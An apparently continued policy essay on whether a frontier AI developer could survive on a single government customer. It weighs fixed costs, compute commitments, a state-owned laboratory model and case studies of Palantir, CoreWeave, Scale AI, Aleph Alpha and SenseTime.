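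A developer that depends on Pentagon revenue might also change its model to suit the Pentagon before anyone asks. Developers usually train several candidate versions of a model and choose among them. If two versions were equally capable but one refused fewer military requests, the developer would have an obvious reason to release that one. It might also drop a planned restriction because staff expected the Pentagon to dislike it. Over several releases, many such small choices could change a model as much as an explicit contract clause.

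Outsiders would have trouble detecting changes that a developer makes by guessing what its customer wants. A court can examine a contract clause or an official's threat, but guessing leaves no such evidence. OMB's disclosure rules don't cover changes made in the hope of pleasing the US government either.

Fear of hold-up could also push the government's preferences into the model that everyone uses. Suppose the developer in the earlier example spends its 50 on improving the shared model instead. The improvement is worth 70 to the government and 30 to other customers, who pay for it whatever the government does. If the government renegotiates and the two sides split the government's 70 equally, the developer receives 35 + 30 = 65 and makes a profit of 15, whereas it lost 5 on the separate government version. A developer that doesn't trust its buyer has a reason to avoid separate versions,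 even when a separate version would be better for its other customers.

Some of these effects could be beneficial. If the buyer insisted on strong security and careful testing, a dependent developer would be more likely to provide them. A government could reasonably prefer a supplier that responds to elected officials over one that answers mainly to its founders.

But a buyer also needs its supplier to tell it when a product isn't ready. Amodei's warning that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons was useful to the Pentagon, whatever it thought of the contract limits. A developer that could not survive without the Pentagon's business would have a strong reason to soften such a warning or withhold it.

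## Whether an AI company can live on one customer

A frontier developer could live on a single government only if it paid roughly $20 billion to $30 billion a year, which is 200 to 300 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic. Companies that adapt other developers' models need much less, and some have relied on one government for years. Suppliers of computing power have grown quickly while one customer provided two-thirds of their revenue, but they carry heavy debts. These three kinds of company differ mainly in their fixed costs, which they can't cut when a customer leaves.

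### How fixed costs change the risk

Suppose several companies each have $1 billion in annual revenue and $900 million in annual costs, and each gets 60 percent of its revenue from one customer. If that customer leaves, the company loses $600 million in annual sales. The percentages in the table are invented, but they reflect how these businesses spend their money.

| Company | Costs it can cut within a year | Lost sales it can replace | Yearly result |
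|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts other developers' models | 50% | None | Loses $50 million |
| Frontier developer | 20% | None | Loses $320 million |
| Computing supplier with no new customer | 10% | None | Loses $410 million |
| Computing supplier with new customers | 10% | 70% | Earns $10 million |

A company that adapts models pays mostly for staff and for metered access to the models, and its bill for access falls as soon as its customer stops sending requests. A frontier developer, however, has already paid to train its model and has usually signed contracts for the next few years' computing power. A computing supplier has the highest fixed costs, but other AI developers can use its chips, while a model trained for one agency's classified work may have no other buyer.

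### What one government would have to pay

Anthropic's share prospectus gives an idea of what it costs to stay at the frontier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. By November 10, its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year.

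No plausible government technology budget could cover Anthropic's commitments. The US government spends a little over $100 billion a year on information technology, and about 80 percent of that keeps existing systems running. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Bigger drone budgets in later years would not help a model developer much, because that money buys vehicles.

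But a developer with one customer would not need most of that capacity, since Anthropic uses much of it to answer millions of customers' requests. It would still have to pay for research and training, which cost the same however many customers there are. The contract it needs is

yearly contract = (research computing + staff and overheads + cost of serving the government) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year. This figure does not separate research from serving customers, so the calculation here assumes that research takes between a third and a half of it, or $13 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic's other costs, excluding staff shares and some donations, are about $18 billion a year. A developer with one customer could do without most of the sales and support staff, so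 the calculation assumes its other costs would be a third of Anthropic's, or $6 billion. It also includes $1 billion to run the model for the government and a profit margin of 10 percent.

| Developer | Research computing | Other costs | Yearly contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's frontier, a third of computing on research | $13 billion | $7 billion | $22 billion |
| At today's frontier, half of computing on research | $20 billion | $7 billion | $30 billion |
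| At next year's frontier, half of the $70.7 billion on research | $35 billion | $7 billion | $47 billion |
| A follower with a tenth of the research computing | $2 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |

The US government could afford the first two contracts. NASA costs about $25 billion a year, and $30 billion is around 3 percent of a $1 trillion defence budget. But either contract would exceed the government's total spending on new information technology, so officials would have to treat the developer like a major weapons or space programme. For the European Union, $25 billion would be more than a tenth of its annual budget.

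The third row of the table is more worrying for the government, because the price of staying at the frontier could rise by more than half in a year. If Congress approved $30 billion and then refused to increase it, the developer would fall behind its commercial rivals while still costing $30 billion.

Paying for a whole developer would also be poor value as an ordinary purchase. Millions of customers now share the cost of training each frontier model, and the Pentagon can buy access for a few hundred million dollars or less. A government that was the only customer would spend at least $20 billion more each year for exclusive use and control. It might decide that control is worth the money, but it couldn't justify the contract by its need for a good model.

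A contract's length matters as much as its size. By the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of what the company had to pay over the following year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The company can tolerate this mismatch because its customers are unlikely to leave all at once, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Even so, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that expensive short-term computing helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

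A developer whose only customer is the government could lose all its revenue at once. To protect itself, it would have to rent computing power on terms as flexible as the government's. Anthropic has one such agreement, with SpaceX. It pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would owe less than $4 billion after giving notice, compared with more than $40 billion over the full contract. Many agreements are much less flexible, such as a 20-year lease with the data centre company TeraWulf that capefearadvisors lists. A lease that long could bankrupt a developer that Congress funded one year at a time.

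### A state-funded laboratory

If a government has to pay all of a developer's costs anyway, it could own the developer. The United States does this with nuclear weapons. The government owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore and contractors run them. Both laboratories have depended mainly on federal money for more than 70 years. Because the government owns the equipment, it has little to gain from a hold-up, since a lower price would only leave its own laboratory short of money.

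The strongest argument for a public AI laboratory is that it would answer to officials whom voters can remove. Frontier developers themselves warn that advanced models could help people build weapons or could escape human control. If they are right, democracies have good reason not to let companies decide what to train, when to stop and who may use the result. A public laboratory would also have no subscriptions to sell, so it could spend a year testing a model without losing customers to a faster rival. If the government had owned a model comparable to Anthropic's in February 2026, it would not have needed to threaten the company, which could have kept its limits without depriving the military of a tool.

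One objection is that a state laboratory cannot refuse the state's demands. Its director, like the head of a company that depends on one customer, might also keep quiet about a model's faults to protect the budget.

The nuclear laboratories offer a partial answer. Each year, their directors write their own assessments of the weapons stockpile, and the law requires the defence and energy secretaries to send these to the president unchanged. A similar rule could let the director of an AI laboratory report that a model was unreliable, even if the defence secretary did not want to hear it. It would not let the director refuse to build the model, and it would not stop a government from using a reliable model for mass surveillance.

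A public laboratory would have practical problems too. It would compete for researchers with companies that pay in valuable shares, and it would not have millions of users reporting its models' mistakes. Public institutions can train language models. Swiss universities released an open one called Apertus in 2025, using a national supercomputer, but it was not close to the frontier.

The follower laboratory in the table, at about $6 billion a year, may be a better use of public money. It could adapt openly published models for secret work and test the models that companies sell. It would also give the government an alternative when a developer refused its terms. The government would still have to buy the most capable models from companies, so a laboratory of this size would not give the public the control proposed in the stronger argument.

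### Companies that adapt other developers' models

Palantir is the best example of an AI company that became less dependent on government without losing it as a customer. In the third quarter of 2024, $320 million of its $726 million in revenue came from the US government, according to Stocktwits' *Palantir Stock On Track To Open At Record High Following Beat-And-Raise Q3*. Two years later, it earned $953 million from the US government and $984 million from American companies, according to Dina's *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (2026). The table also draws on CUNY (2025), Finviz and Constellation Research's *Palantir US commercial revenue jumps 121% in Q3, ups outlook* for 2025, and on 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026) for the latest commercial total.

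| Third quarter | Total revenue | US government | All governments | American companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.73 billion | 44% | 56% | 25% |
| 2025 | $1.18 billion | 41% | 54% | 34% |
| 2026 | $2.31 billion | 41% | 50% | 43% |

The US government's share of Palantir's revenue hardly fell, because its spending with the company almost tripled over the two years. Sales to American companies grew even faster and reduced the share that came from other countries. Palantir would still be in serious trouble if the US government stopped buying, but it could probably survive on its commercial business.

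The government has turned against Palantir before. In the 2010s, the US Army planned to build its own intelligence system and would not consider Palantir's product. Palantir sued in 2016, and a judge ruled that the Army had to look at commercial products first. The Army chose Palantir in 2019 for a contract worth more than $800 million. Palantir could wait because investors kept funding it. It was founded in 2003 and did not make a full-year profit until 2023.

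Palantir also did well despite the dispute over Claude. It had brought the model to the military's classified systems, so the ban could have hurt it badly. Instead, Palantir put other models into its software, and its US government revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 96 percent higher than a year earlier. A company that doesn't train frontier models can lose its main model supplier and still have a product to sell.

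BigBear.ai, a much smaller company, sells mainly to US defence and security agencies. Its revenue fell by 18 percent in the second quarter of 2025, largely because the Army cut back on some programmes. A year later, quarterly revenue had recovered by 13 percent to $36.7 million (Scott, 2026, *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Scores Contract Wins And Deployments But Losses Persist*). Scott reported in November that revenue grew by 31 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but that the company had an operating loss of nearly $100 million.

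That loss was roughly twice the quarter's revenue, although a single quarter can include one-off accounting charges. BigBear.ai has won federal AI contracts worth more than $225 million, according to Scott, and is looking for customers in trade and travel. Government work has kept the company in business but has not made it profitable. Low fixed costs help a company survive losing a programme only if its other programmes make money.

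C3.ai, which makes AI software for industry, depended on a private customer. Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company, accounted for about a third of its revenue in the early 2020s and also sold C3.ai's software to other energy companies. Investors worried that Baker Hughes would leave when the agreement ended in 2025, but it renewed until 2028. C3.ai's revenue nonetheless fell by 19 percent in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Its chief executive, Thomas Siebel, blamed a reorganisation of the sales staff and his own poor health.

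### Suppliers to AI developers

CoreWeave rents out data centres full of AI chips, and most of its revenue has come from Microsoft. Microsoft's share was 62 percent in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported, and rose to 67 percent in 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Microsoft therefore paid about $3.4 billion of the company's $5.1 billion in revenue in 2025.

Meanwhile, CoreWeave was signing contracts with other customers. OpenAI committed up to $6.5 billion in a single order in September 2025, and Meta up to $14.2 billion. At the start of 2025, CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for about 85 percent of its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts. By the third quarter, no customer had more than about 35 percent, according to a summary of *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. New contracts take time to show up in revenue because the company first has to build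 the capacity, so a supplier's current revenue can make it look more dependent on one customer than its contracts suggest.

In March 2025, news reports said that Microsoft had turned down an option to buy about $12 billion of more capacity from CoreWeave. That month, OpenAI signed an agreement with CoreWeave for almost the same amount. CoreWeave could replace that demand quickly because OpenAI needed the same kind of chips and had trouble finding enough of them.

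Customers also had few alternatives when CoreWeave itself failed to deliver on time. Fortune (2025) reported that a data centre CoreWeave was renting fell behind schedule that year, and that the affected customer agreed to a later schedule, so the contract kept its full value. If there had been plenty of spare capacity in the market, the customer might have used the delay to ask for a lower price.

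CoreWeave's weak point is its debt. In the third quarter of 2026 it owed $46.9 billion at an average interest rate of 7.9 percent, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its interest for the quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income of $379 million. It spent $9.4 billion in cash on equipment, while its operations brought in only $2 billion.

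Without customers' advance payments, that $2 billion would have been negative. CoreWeave expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. These payments protect it from a hold-up, but it still has to deliver the computing power on time.

The company also raised its prices by about 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter. At those prices, it might be glad to get some capacity back from an old customer. If supply catches up with demand, new customers might pay too little to cover the interest. The company survived Microsoft's change of plan during a shortage, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen in a glut.

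Scale AI, which supplied developers with training data that contract workers had labelled or written, had much lower fixed costs but a worse year. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million with the company in 2024, or 17 percent of Scale's $870 million in revenue. Google planned to leave because Meta, a rival, now owned almost half of a company that knew what data Google was buying. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale.

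A month later, Scale cut 200 jobs, or 14 percent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. It then put more effort into government work, including a US Army contract worth up to $99 million. By the usual measures, Scale had not depended heavily on any one customer before the deal. But its customers competed with one another and left for the same reason, so having several protected it less than one would expect from the 17 percent. A developer with ten government agencies as customers could face the same problem if a president told them all to leave.

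### A German and a Chinese developer

Aleph Alpha, a German company, tried to build language models for European governments and businesses that did not want to depend on American suppliers. The state of Baden-Württemberg was an early customer. In 2023, Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding from German companies, including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Much of the money was for research and future orders rather than for shares in Aleph Alpha.

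In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest general-purpose models and began selling software that helps organisations use AI models, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company has not published its largest customer's share of revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depended on one buyer. Its total funding of $500 million, even if received in a single year, would have been less than a tenth of the follower's yearly contract in the table. Public customers who preferred a European supplier were not willing to pay for a frontier model.

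SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, had more government business to lose. In 2021, it earned 2.14 billion yuan, 46 percent of its revenue, from its "smart city" division, which sold mainly to local governments. These governments were separate customers but had similar financial problems, as many Chinese cities had spent heavily on pandemic controls while their income from land sales was falling. SenseTime's smart city revenue dropped by almost half in 2022, and its total revenue fell by 19 percent.

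SenseTime then moved into generative AI, which produces text and images. By 2024, this provided 64 percent of its revenue. It could make the change because its existing engineers and large data centre were useful for other work, and because it had raised money from investors before the cities cut their spending. But it lost more than 4 billion yuan in 2024, so its survival depended on investors as well as new customers.

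### Conditions for survival

Dependence on one customer seems easier to survive when the company has low fixed costs, the customer has made a long commitment, the customer would find it hard to leave, and other customers want the same product. The table is a rough judgement of how far each company met these four conditions.

| Company | Low fixed costs | Long commitment | Others want the product | Customer is tied in | Outcome |
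|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fast growth and high profits |
| BigBear.ai | Yes | No | Partly | No | Growth with large losses |
| C3.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Falling revenue in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fast growth and heavy debt |
| Scale AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Job cuts |
| SenseTime | No | No | Partly | No | A new main business and large losses |

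CoreWeave shows that a company can manage without low fixed costs if its customers sign long contracts and others are waiting for its product. Low fixed costs do make it easier to shrink, but Scale AI shows that they don't prevent a painful loss when customers can leave within weeks.

C3.ai is an exception, because its revenue fell even though it met most of the conditions and its main customer renewed. The conditions protect a company only against losing a customer, and C3.ai's problems had other causes. The guaranteed revenue may even have contributed, since a company that can count on a third of its revenue can put off fixing its sales to everyone else. The comparison is also limited to a few well-known companies, most of which could raise money from investors when business was bad. It leaves out companies that failed early and quietly.

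A frontier developer that sold only to the US government would start in a worse position than any company in the table. Its fixed costs would be enormous, and the government can end most contracts whenever it likes. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude. A similar delay would give the developer some warning, but not enough time to build a commercial business. Its best protection would be a general-purpose model that it could sell to private customers at short notice. It would therefore have to avoid training the model so closely to the government's wishes that nobody else wanted it.
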